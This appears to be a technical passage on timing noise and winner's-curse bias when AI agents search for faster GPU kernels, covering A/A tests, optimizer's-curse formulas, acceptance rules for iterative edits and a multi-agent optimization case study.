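Noise of 5% is realistic for short kernels. If it follows a bell curve, repeat timings by Feng and colleagues on an NVIDIA H20 imply noise of about 5% per timing for kernels under 0.1 milliseconds and about 0.4% for kernels over 1 millisecond. For the longer kernels, one or two sessions would usually reveal a 2% difference.

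If each session takes 10 seconds to start and run, 196 sessions for one candidate take about 33 minutes. Reducing the noise is often faster, since halving it cuts the number of sessions needed to a quarter.

Timing the baseline and the candidate in the same session can also help, because part of the noise then affects both and cancels. The formula becomes n = 7.84 × s²/δ², where s is the standard deviation of the log speedup between sessions. If each time has 5% noise and none of it cancels, s is 7.1% and the tester still needs 98 sessions. If half of the variance cancels, s falls to 5% and 49 sessions are enough.

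### Noise in recent benchmarks

Three benchmarks from 2026 show how much results change when researchers repeat different parts of the experiment.

| Source | What the researchers repeated | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Timing the same code | 0.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | Timing the same code on a new cloud machine | About 1% for the median kernel |
| Huang and colleagues | The agent's work on 32 kernels | 4.5% for the average speedup, 9.7% for the median kernel |
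| Liu and colleagues | Judging the same finished program | About 3% for the median program |
| Liu and colleagues | Judging an agent's whole set of programs | 1.5 points in the overall score |
| Liu and colleagues | The agent's work on 32 programs | 2.5 and 4.4 points in the overall score |
| Budanaz and colleagues | The agent's work on one kernel | Standard deviation of the log speedup from near 0 to 1.7 |

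Huang and colleagues conclude that the variation between runs comes from the agent, not the timing. Their numbers support this, although the paper does not make clear whether the 0.2% timing variation applies to single kernels or to the average over all 32. If it applies to the average, independent errors for single kernels could be √32 times as large, or about 1.1%, which would still be much smaller than the 9.7% from running the agent again.

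Liu and colleagues froze 96 final programs from the model GPT-6 Astra and 77 from Hy4-Preview, then judged each one twice more without calling the models. For GPT-6 Astra, differences between repeated judgings of the same program account for about a third of the variance in score between independent runs. The paper acknowledges that this share is very uncertain because each agent had only three runs. For Hy4-Preview, the share is about an eighth.

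Some of the variation from re-judging came from the correctness checks rather than speed. Ten of the 173 programs passed these checks in one judgment and failed in the other. Seven of the ten had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and the other three failed to run in one of the two judgments.

Budanaz and colleagues ran an A/A test on agents instead of timers. Two models worked on four kernels, 20 times each at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. On a string-matching kernel at the higher temperature, Qwen3.8-27B's speedups ranged from 0.51 to 99.5. The runs had produced different algorithms. The textbook method had a median speedup of 0.90, while a lookup table combined with several CPU threads reached 79.4.

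Lowering the temperature to zero narrowed the range for that model but widened it for the other, OSS-120B, whose speedups on the same kernel then ranged from 1.0 to 70.3. Budanaz and colleagues use the same kind of sample-size calculation as above to work out how small a speedup their benchmark can detect. With one run on each of 40 kernels, a change to an agent must make its code about 1.3 to 2 times as fast for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

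Huang and colleagues show that timing noise can be very small on a controlled machine, but their CPU samples each last at least 10 milliseconds, so their results don't establish that it is small for a GPU kernel that runs for 5 microseconds. Noise can be far larger on a less controlled machine, even for CPU code. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on machines that were also running training, a program's rank among human solutions moved by an average of 41.2 percentile points.

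### Positive controls

A harness can pass an A/A test and still be useless. If it measures only launch time, it will show a speedup of 1 for two identical kernels, but also for two kernels when one does twice as much work as the other. The tester therefore also needs a positive control, a case with a known difference that the harness should detect.

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* gives good evidence that such controls are worth the effort. The researchers found four of the ten measurement errors in their 19 experiments by running a known-good, hand-written kernel through the full pipeline. The paper also describes a missing setting that would have made nearly all Triton kernels appear to fail to compile, when the harness could not run any Triton kernel. Without a kernel that should work, a tester could easily blame the AI model for such a result.

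Controls can test whether the correctness checks accept valid programs and reject faulty ones. Liu and colleagues prepared 14 variants of two programs, six valid and eight with deliberate faults. The harness accepted all six valid variants and rejected all eight faulty ones.

To check the timing, the tester can write one kernel that repeats a calculation 100 times and another that repeats it 102 times. The second should take about 2% longer if the repeated work takes up nearly all of the running time and the compiler does not remove it. At 5% noise, with 98 sessions per kernel, the harness should detect this difference in about four out of five attempts. The size of the measured difference can also reveal timer overhead. If the kernel takes 5 microseconds and the timer adds 5 more, the 2% difference will appear as 1%, however many sessions the tester runs.

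## How much picking the fastest of n candidates overstates its speed

An A/A test shows how far off one measured speedup is likely to be. When a search keeps the best of many measurements, the winner's measured speedup is too high on average. The size of the error depends on the number of candidates, the noise, and how much the candidates' true speeds differ.

### A model of the selection

Suppose a search times n candidates for the same problem. For each one,

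measured log speedup = true log speedup + noise.

The true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The noise in the final number that the search compares, after any averaging over runs, is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and is independent across candidates. For now, we assume the baseline's time is known exactly.

The variances of the two parts add, so the measured values have a standard deviation of √(s² + σ²). The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is, on average, κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ depends only on n.

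| n | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 40 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 2.16 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is therefore

measured lead = κ√(s² + σ²).

Only part of this lead is real. Among candidates measured at 10% above the average, some are truly that fast and others are slower kernels with lucky timings. With bell curves, the average true lead of such a group is its measured lead times the reliability, s²/(s² + σ²), which is the share of the variance in measured speeds that comes from real differences. It follows that

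true lead = κs²/√(s² + σ²)

overstatement = κσ²/√(s² + σ²).

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same formulas for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. They note that the rule for the true lead is the breeder's equation. When a farmer breeds only from the cows that gave the most milk, the daughters give more than average but less than their mothers did, because some of the mothers' high yield came from good feed or luck.

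### Three searches with 16 candidates

The following cases are calculated from the formulas with n = 16. Percentages are log speedups times 100, so a lead of 10.3% means a ratio of 1.11.

| True spread s | Noise σ | Reliability | Measured lead | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| 3% | 5% | 0.26 | 10.3% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 3% | 1% | 0.90 | 5.6% | 5.0% | 0.6% |

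With 16 identical kernels, measurement noise alone makes the winner appear about 9% faster than the average candidate. When the true speeds have a spread of 3%, the search does find a faster kernel, but about three quarters of its measured lead is noise. Reducing the noise to 1% nearly halves the measured lead and nearly doubles the true one, so a team that improved its timing this way would report smaller speedups even though it was choosing faster kernels.

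These leads are relative to the average candidate, which may be slower than the baseline. If the average candidate in the second case is 5% slower than the baseline, the winner has a measured speedup of about 1.05 and a true speedup of about 0.98. It is probably still one of the better candidates, but the user would be better off keeping the baseline.

When the noise is larger than the real differences, trying more candidates raises the overstatement faster than the true lead. In the second case, going from 16 candidates to 100 raises the true lead from 2.7% to 3.9% and the overstatement from 7.6% to 10.7%. Using about the same number of timings to measure 16 candidates repeatedly works better. With six independent timings of each candidate, the noise falls to about 2%, the true lead is 4.4% and the overstatement is 2.0%. This also requires generating and compiling 84 fewer kernels.

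Best-of-n is still a reasonable way to choose. In all three cases, the winner's true lead is zero or positive, and when every candidate's measurement is equally noisy, the one that measured fastest is also the best guess at which is truly fastest. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies online experiments in which a company deploys whichever version of a product did best. It separates the overstatement of the winner's value from the regret, which is how much worse the winner is than the truly best option. In its simulations, deploying the version with the highest measured average kept regret low, whereas the best way to estimate the winner's value depended on how much the versions really differed.

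Noise also lowers the true speed of the kernel that gets chosen. In the second kernel case, the truly fastest of the 16 candidates is on average κs, or 5.3%, faster than the mean candidate. The chosen one is 2.7% faster than the mean, so the regret is 2.6%, about a third of the error in the reported number. With 1% noise, the regret falls to about 0.3%.

The overstatement is negligible when timings are precise enough. In the CPU benchmark by Huang and colleagues, an agent can make up to 40 calls per kernel to compile, test or inspect its code, and its best correct version counts. With the reported timing variation of 0.2%, the best of 40 identical versions would look only 0.4% too fast, or 2.4% if the variation for single kernels is nearer 1.1%. When the limit rose from 40 calls to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose by 23 to 25%. Picking the best of 100 identical versions instead of 40 would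 add less than half a percent, so nearly all of that gain must be real.

### Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse

The result is much older than AI-written kernels. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who estimate the value of several options, such as research projects or oil fields, and choose the one with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the estimates, and with ten it is 1.54 times. These are the values of κ for n = 3 and n = 10. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces the term to their paper.

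A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019) shows that the bias does not depend on bell curves. Call the candidate with the best measurement W and the truly fastest candidate B. Then

measured(W) − true(W) ≥ measured(W) − true(B) ≥ measured(B) − true(B).

The first step holds because B is truly at least as fast as W, and the second because W's measurement is at least as good as B's. The last difference is the error in measuring one fixed kernel, which averages zero if the timer is unbiased. W's overstatement is at least as large as this error in every case, so its average cannot be negative. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or equally large either, since the assumptions affect only the size of the bias.

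The bias shrinks when the candidates' true speeds are far apart, because noise then rarely changes which one measures fastest. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the paper gives results for three options with evenly spaced true values. The table converts these results to kernels measured with 5% noise.

| Gap between neighbouring kernels | Overstatement | Chance of picking the fastest |
|---|---|---|
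| 0% | 4.2% | 33% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 50% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 92% |
| 15% | 0.4% | 98% |

The original paper reported much smaller overstatements because of an error in its simulation. For a gap equal to the noise, it gave an overstatement of 0.22 standard deviations instead of 0.54. Ben-Haim's notes reproduce the uncorrected figures, so anyone who looks up the result should check which version they have found.

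### When the assumptions fail

Kernel searches break the assumptions of the model in several ways, and some of them change the answer a lot.

The true speeds of AI-generated kernels rarely follow a bell curve, because many candidates are slow. In an invented example with 5% noise, eight of 16 candidates are close to the baseline, with a true spread of 1%, and the other eight take 50% longer. Calculated from all 16, s is about 20%, and the formula gives an overstatement of 2.1%. But the slow kernels have almost no chance of winning, so the winner is effectively chosen from the other eight, for which the overstatement is 7.0%. It is therefore safer to calculate s only from candidates that could plausibly win.

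Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are more common than under a bell curve, affects the formula's accuracy differently depending on the direction of the errors. Most disturbances slow a kernel down. A candidate delayed this way loses, so a long tail of slow timings raises σ without helping any candidate win, and the formula's estimate of the overstatement is too high. Rare timings that are much too fast make the estimate too low. For example, if all the candidates are identical and have 1% noise, but a fault makes 2% of the timings come out 20% too fast, the standard deviation of the errors is about 3%.

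| Candidates | Chance that at least one timing is faulty | Overstatement from the formula | Actual average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28% | 5.2% | 7% |
| 100 | 87% | 7.5% | 18% |

With 100 candidates, the search will usually pick one with a faulty timing. The formula accounts for little of this effect because κ grows slowly with n, while the chance of at least one rare fault grows almost in proportion to n when n is small.

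Noise can also differ between candidates. According to *OptiML*, short kernels and kernels that rely heavily on the cache tend to have noisier timings. If eight of 16 equally fast kernels have 2% noise and the other eight have 8%, one of the noisier eight measures fastest about 97% of the time, and the average overstatement is more than 11%. Over many rounds, a search could select for whatever makes timings erratic.

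When some kernels' measurements are noisier than others', the kernel with the fastest measurement doesn't always have the highest expected true speed. Suppose the true speeds have a spread of 3% around the average. A kernel measured at 10% above the average with 8% noise has an expected true lead of only 1.2%, while one measured at 7% above with 2% noise has an expected true lead of 4.8%.

An error in the baseline's time adds the same amount to every candidate's log speedup, so it cannot change which one wins. It averages out over many problems if each has its own unbiased baseline timing. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of shared errors with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the two estimates always have the same error, it is too high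 only 50% of the time, and the average bias is zero.

The σ in the formula should therefore exclude any error that all candidates share. Suppose the baseline and every candidate each have 5% timing noise, so a single log speedup has 7.1% noise. If all 16 identical candidates are compared with one baseline timing, the right σ is 5% and the overstatement is 8.8%. If the harness times the baseline again for each candidate and none of the noise cancels, σ is 7.1% and the overstatement rises to 12.5%. Interleaving is still worthwhile when slow drift causes much of the noise, because drift cancels. Without drift, averaging many baseline runs gives a better reference than one new run per candidate.

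Systematic error that is the same for all candidates also moves every speedup by the same amount. The more harmful kind varies with the code, as when a warm cache favours kernels that read a large table. If d is the spread of such errors between candidates, the overstatement becomes

κ(σ² + d²)/√(s² + σ² + d²).

More repeats reduce the random noise σ but not the systematic spread d. With 16 candidates, a true spread of 3% and a systematic spread of 2%, the overstatement is still 2.0% after enough repeats to remove all the random noise.

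Differences between machines have the same effect if a team searches on one machine and uses the kernel on another. Chen reports a text-generation setting that made a task 1.174 times as fast on one machine but only 1.0049 times as fast on a second. The setting was for a complete serving system, and ordinary hardware differences could explain the gap without any selection. But a search on the first machine would favour such settings, and repeated timings there would show the same gain.

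*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large this kind of error can get in a simulation of placing refugees in cities. The data were constructed so that no method could do better than random placement, but a standard approach, which uses a statistical model both to choose the placements and to estimate their benefit, produced an estimated employment gain of around 60%. The paper also shows that choosing with one half of the data and evaluating with the other does not solve the problem if the models make systematic errors. A kernel harness has the same weakness if it uses a faulty timer both to choose the winner and to check it.

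The formula can also overestimate the bias in practice. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measures the bias in AutoML, where software tries many machine-learning models on a dataset. For each of 58 datasets, the paper compares the best test score among the first n candidates with the test score of the candidate that separate validation data would have picked. The average difference was 0.11 percentage points of accuracy for two candidates, 0.13 for ten and 0.27 for 80.

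A common approximation, σ√(2 ln n), gave an upper limit of 1.30 points for 80 candidates, about five times too high. Only a small part of this error comes from the approximation, which uses √(2 ln 80) = 2.96 where the exact κ is about 2.43. The bias would be smaller still if the candidates really differed or made the same mistakes on the same test data. Many searches also stopped before 80 candidates, so the average for 80 includes shorter searches. For kernels, the formula's result is therefore best treated as a rough estimate, and timing the winner again is better than subtracting that estimate from the reported speedup.

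### The effect on benchmark totals

Averaging speedups over a benchmark's many problems mostly cancels the random errors in single timings, but it does not cancel the bias from selection, because that bias has the same sign on every problem.

Suppose a benchmark has 250 problems, the noise is 5%, and an AI model writes five candidates for each problem, all exactly as fast as the baseline. If the benchmark keeps the candidate with the fastest measured time, the expected measured log speedup is 1.16 × 5%, or 5.8%, on every problem, so the geometric mean speedup is about 1.06. Its 95% confidence interval is narrow, about 1.055 to 1.064. Adding more problems would narrow the interval further but leave it centered near 1.06, even though the true speedup is 1.

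The share of problems with a speedup above 1 is even more misleading in this example. If the baseline's time is known exactly, at least one of the five candidates looks faster on 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%, of problems. If the baseline is instead timed once, with the same noise as each candidate, each of the six timings is equally likely to be the fastest, so a candidate beats the baseline on 5/6, or 83%, of problems.

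Measurement noise can also make a slower kernel look faster than the baseline. If the baseline is timed exactly and all five candidates are 5% slower, at least one still looks faster on 58% of problems. With 16 candidates, this rises to 94%.

A stricter threshold reduces false speedups if it is high enough compared with the noise. If five candidates were all exactly as fast as the baseline, the fastest measured speedup would be above 1.05 on 59% of problems and above 1.1 on 13%. With 1% noise, it would pass either threshold on almost no problems.

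Some scoring rules add to the bias. *KernelBand* (2025) compares its system for optimising kernels with a method that writes 20 variants and keeps the fastest. It counts a failure or a slower kernel as a speedup of 1, because a user would fall back on the original. This describes deployment reasonably well if the user knows the true speeds, but with noisy timings the rule removes unlucky results and keeps lucky ones. At 5% noise, a single candidate that truly ties the baseline would get an average log speedup of 2.0%, and the fastest of 20 such candidates would average 9.3%. The paper adds up running times over at least ten input sizes per problem. If ten sizes contributed equally and their errors were independent, the 9.3% would fall to about 3%.

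The bias also distorts comparisons between methods and between compute budgets. With 5% noise, the best of two identical kernels has a typical measured speedup of 1.03, the best of 16 has 1.09 and the best of 100 has 1.13. On a graph, this looks like a steady gain from extra computing power. The fall-back rule makes the problem harder to spot, because a curve of the best result so far can never go down.

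A method that makes more attempts will usually win a comparison of best results, even if its candidates are no better. Qu and colleagues compared a search in which a language model chose what to try next with one that followed a fixed formula. Given equal time, the language model's best kernel beat the formula's on 35 of 38 problems, but the language model's search had also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, that search would have the best result on about 27 of the 38 problems (2.4/3.4, or 71%).

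The actual count was higher, probably because each attempt in these searches can build on earlier ones. When Qu and colleagues compared equal numbers of attempts, the language model's search won on only 15, so they attribute its success to the number of attempts and not to better choices. The count of wins doesn't show how much of the extra speed is real, because the expected share is 71% whether true speed or lucky timing decides the winner.

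Chen compared two search settings and treated the difference between their best results as noise, which seems right. Each setting had 20 attempts at the same kernel, and their best times were 2.4840 and 2.4957 milliseconds, a difference of 0.5%. If all the attempts were equally fast and were measured with 1% noise, the difference between the two best times would have a standard deviation of about 0.7%.

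### A test of the model on self-improving AI systems

Hu and Tang tested the selection model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model usually writes four new versions of the instructions for a task, such as sorting questions by type or solving school maths problems. The system scores each version on a small set of test items and keeps the best if it beats the current one. The noise comes from the choice of items, because a version can do well on 16 items that happen to suit it.

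To find out how good each version really was, the researchers also scored it on 600 items that the search had not used. They repeatedly split these items into a small set for picking the best version of each round and a larger set for checking it. They then compared the winner's lead over the average version on the small set with its lead on the larger one. They did this in nine settings, with different models, tasks and software, and with selection sets of 8 to 256 items.

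With 16 items, the winner's held-out lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. In the kernel example with 3% true spread and 5% noise, the share is 26%. Across all settings and set sizes, the model's predictions of this share were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points with assumed bell curves and 3.4 points with the actual distribution of true effects. The bell-curve version predicted too large a share where a few disastrous rewrites had stretched the distribution, much as very slow kernels do. These results are good support for the formula, although the researchers took its inputs from the same data they used to test it.

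A harder test used inputs from separate earlier runs to predict how much real loops would overstate the gain from the first change they accepted. With 16 items, the overstatement averaged 9.1 points of accuracy across all settings, and the model predicted 9.0. With 64 items, it averaged 3.2 points, and the model predicted 3.8. Predictions for single settings were much further off. In one setting, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0. In another, the overstatement was 1.9 and the prediction was 5.9. Each of these settings had only four to six accepted changes.

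The same bias appeared in GEPA, a program for improving instructions. When it used 16 items to choose between versions, it reported an average gain of 38.8 points on the question-sorting task, while the held-out gain was 19.2. On a task with messages from bank customers, it reported a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was about 1. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the model predicted.

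Hu and Tang studied the choice of prompts and did not test code. Their result may not apply equally to kernels, because adding test items predictably reduces the noise in a prompt's score, whereas repeated timings in one process may share an error that more runs do not reduce. The same test would be easy to run on kernels. A team could time every candidate from a search in two separate sessions, pick the winner from the first, and see how much of its lead remains in the second.

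## Deciding when to keep a change during an iterative search

In an iterative search, an AI agent edits the current best kernel, and the loop keeps the edited version if it measures faster. Every step can select an edit because of a lucky timing, and each decision determines which kernel later edits have to beat.

In *KernelArc* (Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026), agents write the edits and a separate program called the guard decides which to keep. The guard checks each candidate kernel's results on every test input, times the kernel, and makes it the new best only if it is faster than the old one by a set margin. A correct candidate that comes close may stay as the agent's working version without replacing the best. The guard undoes anything worse. After a set number of timed edits without a new best, the agent has to try a different algorithm, programming language or data layout.

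Timing noise hardly matters while the gains are large. In five single-agent runs on an attention kernel, the best version after about 100 candidates was on average 143 times as fast as the starting one. But later gains can be very small. On another task, one new best version raised the benchmark's score only from 0.4905 to 0.4915.

### What noise does to 100 edits that change nothing

Suppose an agent makes 100 edits that leave a kernel's speed unchanged, and each timing has independent noise of 2%. The outcome depends on what the loop compares each edit with.

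If the loop stores the best kernel's original reading and never times that kernel again, each edit has to beat the luckiest reading so far. About four of the 100 edits will, and the stored reading ends about 5% too fast (2.51 × 2%). If the next edit is truly 3% faster, the loop will still reject it about five times in six because its reading won't beat the stored one. Hu and Tang call this effect lock-in.

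A lucky reading can also mislead the agents. The pseudocode for *KernelArc* has no step that re-times the best kernel, so after a lucky reading the search could appear to plateau, and an agent could abandon a good approach. The agents also share a memory of successes and dead ends, each with an explanation. By default, the memory keeps the 16 successes with the highest measured speedups for each type of kernel, which favours lucky ones. A real gain that lost to a lucky reading could enter the memory as a dead end. The guard's margin reduces the number of false successes, but real gains must also exceed it.

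Timing the current kernel again at every step prevents lock-in but can inflate the reported total speedup. Each comparison has noise of 2.8% (√2 × 2%), and about half of the 100 neutral edits appear faster. Those 50 have an average measured gain of about 2.3%. If the loop multiplies these gains together, it reports a speedup of about 3.1×, although the final kernel is exactly as fast as the first.

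The result is worse if the edits do slight harm. If every edit makes the kernel take 1% longer, about 36 of the 100 still pass. The final kernel takes about 1.4 times as long as the first, but multiplying the measured gains gives a twofold speedup. Hu and Tang prove more generally that if every proposal does the same harm and each round uses fresh measurements, performance drifts downwards even though every accepted change shows a measured gain.

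With a stored best, only two or three of these harmful edits would pass. Lock-in therefore protects somewhat against bad edits, but it also blocks good ones.

### Rules for accepting an edit

The following table compares several acceptance rules. The figures are calculated assuming independent, bell-curve noise of 2% per timing. A pair is one fresh timing of the current kernel and one of the edited version.

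| Rule | Neutral edits accepted, out of 100 | Chance of missing a 3% gain | Timings per neutral edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than the stored best | 4 | 83% after 100 neutral edits | 1 |
| Faster in one pair | 50 | 14% | 2 |
| At least 3% faster in one pair | 14 | 50% | 2 |
| Gain above half the current kernel's range, four batches of each | 10 | 28% | 8 |
| Statistical test on 11 pairs | 7 | 4% | 22 |
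| Faster in one pair, then again in a fresh pair | 25 | 27% | 3 |
| Faster in one pair, then a test on 11 fresh pairs | 3 | 18% | 13 |

A minimum effect size is the easiest rule to add. *OptiML* does warmup runs, takes the median of several timings, and discards candidates whose improvement falls below a threshold. But a fixed percentage suits only one level of noise. At 2% noise, a 3% minimum lets through 14 of 100 neutral edits. At 0.5% noise, it lets through almost none but needlessly rejects real gains of 2%.

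*OptiML* also has a language model judge whether the profiler's counters support the claimed gain. If an edit is supposed to reduce memory traffic, for example, the number of bytes read should fall. The counters are a useful second kind of evidence, but *OptiML* warns that they can also be unstable for short kernels and can improve when the running time doesn't.

Yin and colleagues base the threshold on the measured noise. A candidate must improve by more than half the range of the current kernel's batch times, divided by their median. This adapts to a noisy machine or a short kernel, but how strict it is depends on the number of batches. With two batches of each kernel, about 30 of 100 neutral edits would pass. With ten, almost none would, but the threshold would average 3.1%, so the loop would miss a real 3% gain about half the time. The range grows with more batches while the error in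 the average time shrinks, so a threshold based on the standard error would avoid this problem.

A statistical test on repeated pairs misses few real gains, but it takes the most GPU time. Choosing with one set of timings and confirming with another takes less, because only edits that pass the first comparison need the second. In the table's last row, the single screening pair causes most of the missed gains. A screen that rejects only clearly slower edits would miss fewer.

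When the agent writes many candidates at once, the harness can also time some candidates more often than others. In successive halving, it times every candidate briefly, drops the slower half, gives the rest more repeats, and continues until one is left. In racing, it drops a candidate as soon as its timings make it unlikely to be the fastest. Suppose 12 of 16 candidates are 20% slower than the current kernel, and one of the other four is 3% faster than the remaining three. If the harness splits 64 timings equally, each candidate gets four, and it fails to pick the fastest about 5% of the time. If it drops the 12 slow ones after one timing each, the other four get 13 timings each, and it fails less than 0.1% of the time.

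Racing finds the best candidate in a group but doesn't show that this candidate beats the current kernel. If the four remaining candidates are all exactly as fast as the current kernel, and the harness times all five kernels equally often, one of the four will look fastest 80% of the time. The winner therefore still needs a separate test against the current kernel.

A language model can eliminate some candidates early without timing them on a GPU. In *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a candidate's code and predicts its speedup, and the search reserves GPU timings for promising or uncertain candidates. The model chooses among eight ranges of speedup, spaced a factor of about 1.4 apart. These ranges are fine enough to remove clearly slow candidates but far too coarse to judge a 3% gain.

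### An acceptance test on a shared accelerator

*A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes an acceptance rule used in practice. Over 12 days in September 2026, a group of AI agents optimised three kernels of a language model for a competition, which scored them by the geometric mean of the three speedups. The kernels ran on RNGD, an AI accelerator from FuriosaAI. The agents could reach the device only through a shared queue, which allowed each account two jobs at a time.

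Early in the run, the loop accepted a change only if it gained at least 3%. At first, the loop estimated the gain from the compiler's planned schedule, which was a poor predictor of the gain on the device. Four candidates with planned gains of 6.7 to 14% gained at most 2.7% on the device. The loop then applied the same threshold to device timings, but few changes passed because most were worth less than 3% on their own. Chun's later rule was meant to let smaller gains accumulate.

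The noise also fell sharply when the organisers changed their timer. The accelerator has two halves that start at slightly different times, and the original timer covered both, so its measurements included the varying delay between them. For one kernel, reruns of the same program a few minutes apart differed by a median of 8.5%. The new timer measured each half separately, and that kernel's coefficient of variation was then 0.64%, although this is a different measure of spread from the median difference. With the original timer, the acceptance rule had to subtract the delay from each program's time, and it later compared only runs with matching delays.

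The later acceptance test ran the current version and the candidate in pairs, as two jobs submitted one second apart, in alternating order. For each pair, it calculated

g = ln(candidate's score / current version's score).

It then divided the mean of g by its standard error to get z, and the candidate passed if z was at least 1.64 after 11 pairs. The test could stop after five pairs if z was above 4 or below −2. A submission to the competition also needed an estimated gain of at least 0.5%.

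One change to how a kernel divided its work between the two halves passed with z = 8.07. The competition's own timer then separately confirmed the gain, measuring 2.8% fewer clock cycles for that kernel.

Chun found that pairing the jobs did not cancel any noise, so it made the test no more precise. If a slow moment had affected both jobs in a pair, their errors would have been correlated, but the correlation over 1,354 pairs was −0.001. Chun also found that the two jobs ran at the same time in only 35% of the pairs that could be checked, and that the queue did not report which device ran each job. The test was still a valid comparison of repeated readings. With independent noise, however, the loop could have reused earlier readings of the current version and spent more device time on the candidate, as long as conditions stayed the same.

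The test also passed neutral changes too often. A threshold of 1.64 gives a false-pass rate of 5% only if the tester knows the noise exactly. Estimating the noise from 5 to 11 pairs raises the rate to between 7 and 9%, and stopping early or testing a change repeatedly raises it further. To keep the rate at 5% in a single test, the threshold should be about 2.13 for 5 pairs and 1.81 for 11.

The 0.5% minimum for submissions probably gave more protection than the test did. The score averages three kernels, so a 3% gain in one raises it by only about 1%. Given the noise levels Chun reports, the mean of 11 pairs should have a standard error of about 0.14% if errors in the three kernels are independent. A 0.5% gain would then be more than three standard errors.

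Finally, the test had no separate verdict for slower code, so "flat" covered both neutral and slower candidates. Of 174 tests, 110 ended with that verdict. Nineteen of the 110 had a z of −1.64 or below, while chance would produce about 9 to 14 such values, and four had a z below −8. Those four candidates were almost certainly slower, but an agent that saw only the verdict could have assumed they were harmless and built on them.

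The loop also raced 337 automatically generated variants. Four won their races, but only one of those passed the acceptance test. Some of the other three may have won by chance. If none of the 337 had changed the kernel's true speed and winning had required a measured gain of 2.5 standard deviations, about two would have won by chance.

The final kernels scored 9.29 and placed seventh of 79 teams on the public leaderboard. Two readings of the same submission could differ by up to 1.0%, and the teams in sixth and eighth place scored within 0.4% of it, so the rank is partly luck. The speedup is far too large for noise to explain. Chun did not run the loop with a different acceptance test, so it is unknown how much of the speedup came from the one he used.

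### Whether strict rules help over a whole run

Hu and Tang compared rules over whole runs, following a plan they wrote before the study began. As in their other experiments, language models rewrote their own instructions, and the true gains were measured on held-out items. They ran each rule eight times for each of four combinations of model and task. The table gives the results for loops that scored changes on 16 items.

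| Rule | Changes accepted in 32 runs | Harmful ones among them | Final accuracy compared with simple acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance: keep the best if it beats the current version | 69 | 19 | |
| Choose on half the items, confirm on the other half | 31 | 5 | 1.6 points lower |
| Calibrated Bayesian rule | 50 | 15 | 2.1 points lower |
| Significance test at 5% | 3 | 0 | 5.1 points lower |

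The Bayesian rule accepts a change if its expected true gain is positive, given what pilot runs showed about typical changes. Both this rule and select-then-confirm fell short over all 32 runs, but neither shortfall was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and 0.19, respectively). The two rules failed to help, but the results don't show that they are harmful.

One possible reason is that select-then-confirm avoided 14 harmful changes but also lost 24 that did no harm. The significance test accepted almost nothing, because 16 items are too few to confirm a typical gain. Simple acceptance already had some protection because the loop reused the same 16 items, so later changes had to beat a current version whose score was too high by luck. After ten generations, that score was on average 13.6 points too high, even with the starting instruction's own error corrected for. Hu and Tang think this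 lock-in may have made simple acceptance more cautious, but their experiments do not isolate its effect.

On question sorting, measuring on more items helped more than stricter acceptance rules. With simple acceptance, going from 16 to 256 items raised the final gain by 10.5 points for one model and 6.4 for another. On maths problems, the extra items made no clear difference.

Hu and Tang did not test code, and their results may not carry over to kernels. In their tests, select-then-confirm had to split a fixed set of items, which left only eight for each decision. A kernel harness can take new timings to confirm a gain, and can time the current kernel again so that a lucky earlier measurement does not bias the comparison. It can also easily estimate the noise in a comparison with an A/A test.

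Their formula for the Bayesian rule shows how repeats change the best threshold. If the true gains of proposed edits have mean μ and spread s, and the comparison has independent noise e, the loop should accept an edit when

measured gain > −μe²/s².

Suppose that edits make a kernel 2% slower on average, with a spread of 3%, and that each timing has 2% noise. With one pair per edit, e is 2.8% and the threshold is 1.8%. With 11 pairs, e is 0.85% and the threshold is only 0.16%. If the quality of the edits stays the same throughout, the formula gives these average results after 100 edits:

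| Pairs per edit | Acceptance rule | True speedup | Speedup from multiplying measured gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any gain | 1.16 | 2.30 |
| 1 | At least 1.8% | 1.24 | 2.06 |
| 11 | Any gain | 1.52 | 1.63 |
| 11 | At least 0.16% | 1.52 | 1.63 |

The right threshold improves the search modestly when comparisons are noisy, but keeping any change that measures faster works just as well with enough repeats. This agrees with the finding that stricter rules are a poor substitute for better measurement, and suggests that a kernel search should prioritize repeats. Even with 11 pairs, multiplying the measured gains together overstates the overall speedup.

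Repeated timings are not always worth the time they take. In this example, timing 11 pairs per edit produces more true speedup per hour than timing one pair with a threshold of 1.8% only if writing and compiling an edit takes longer than about 19 timings. Khan and colleagues report that compiling a CUDA candidate can take tens of seconds. If each timing needs a new process and takes 10 seconds, compilation takes only as long as a few timings, so it is better to spend the time trying more edits. If the harness alternates the two kernels within one process, 11 pairs can take well under a second, but the readings then share any error specific to that process.

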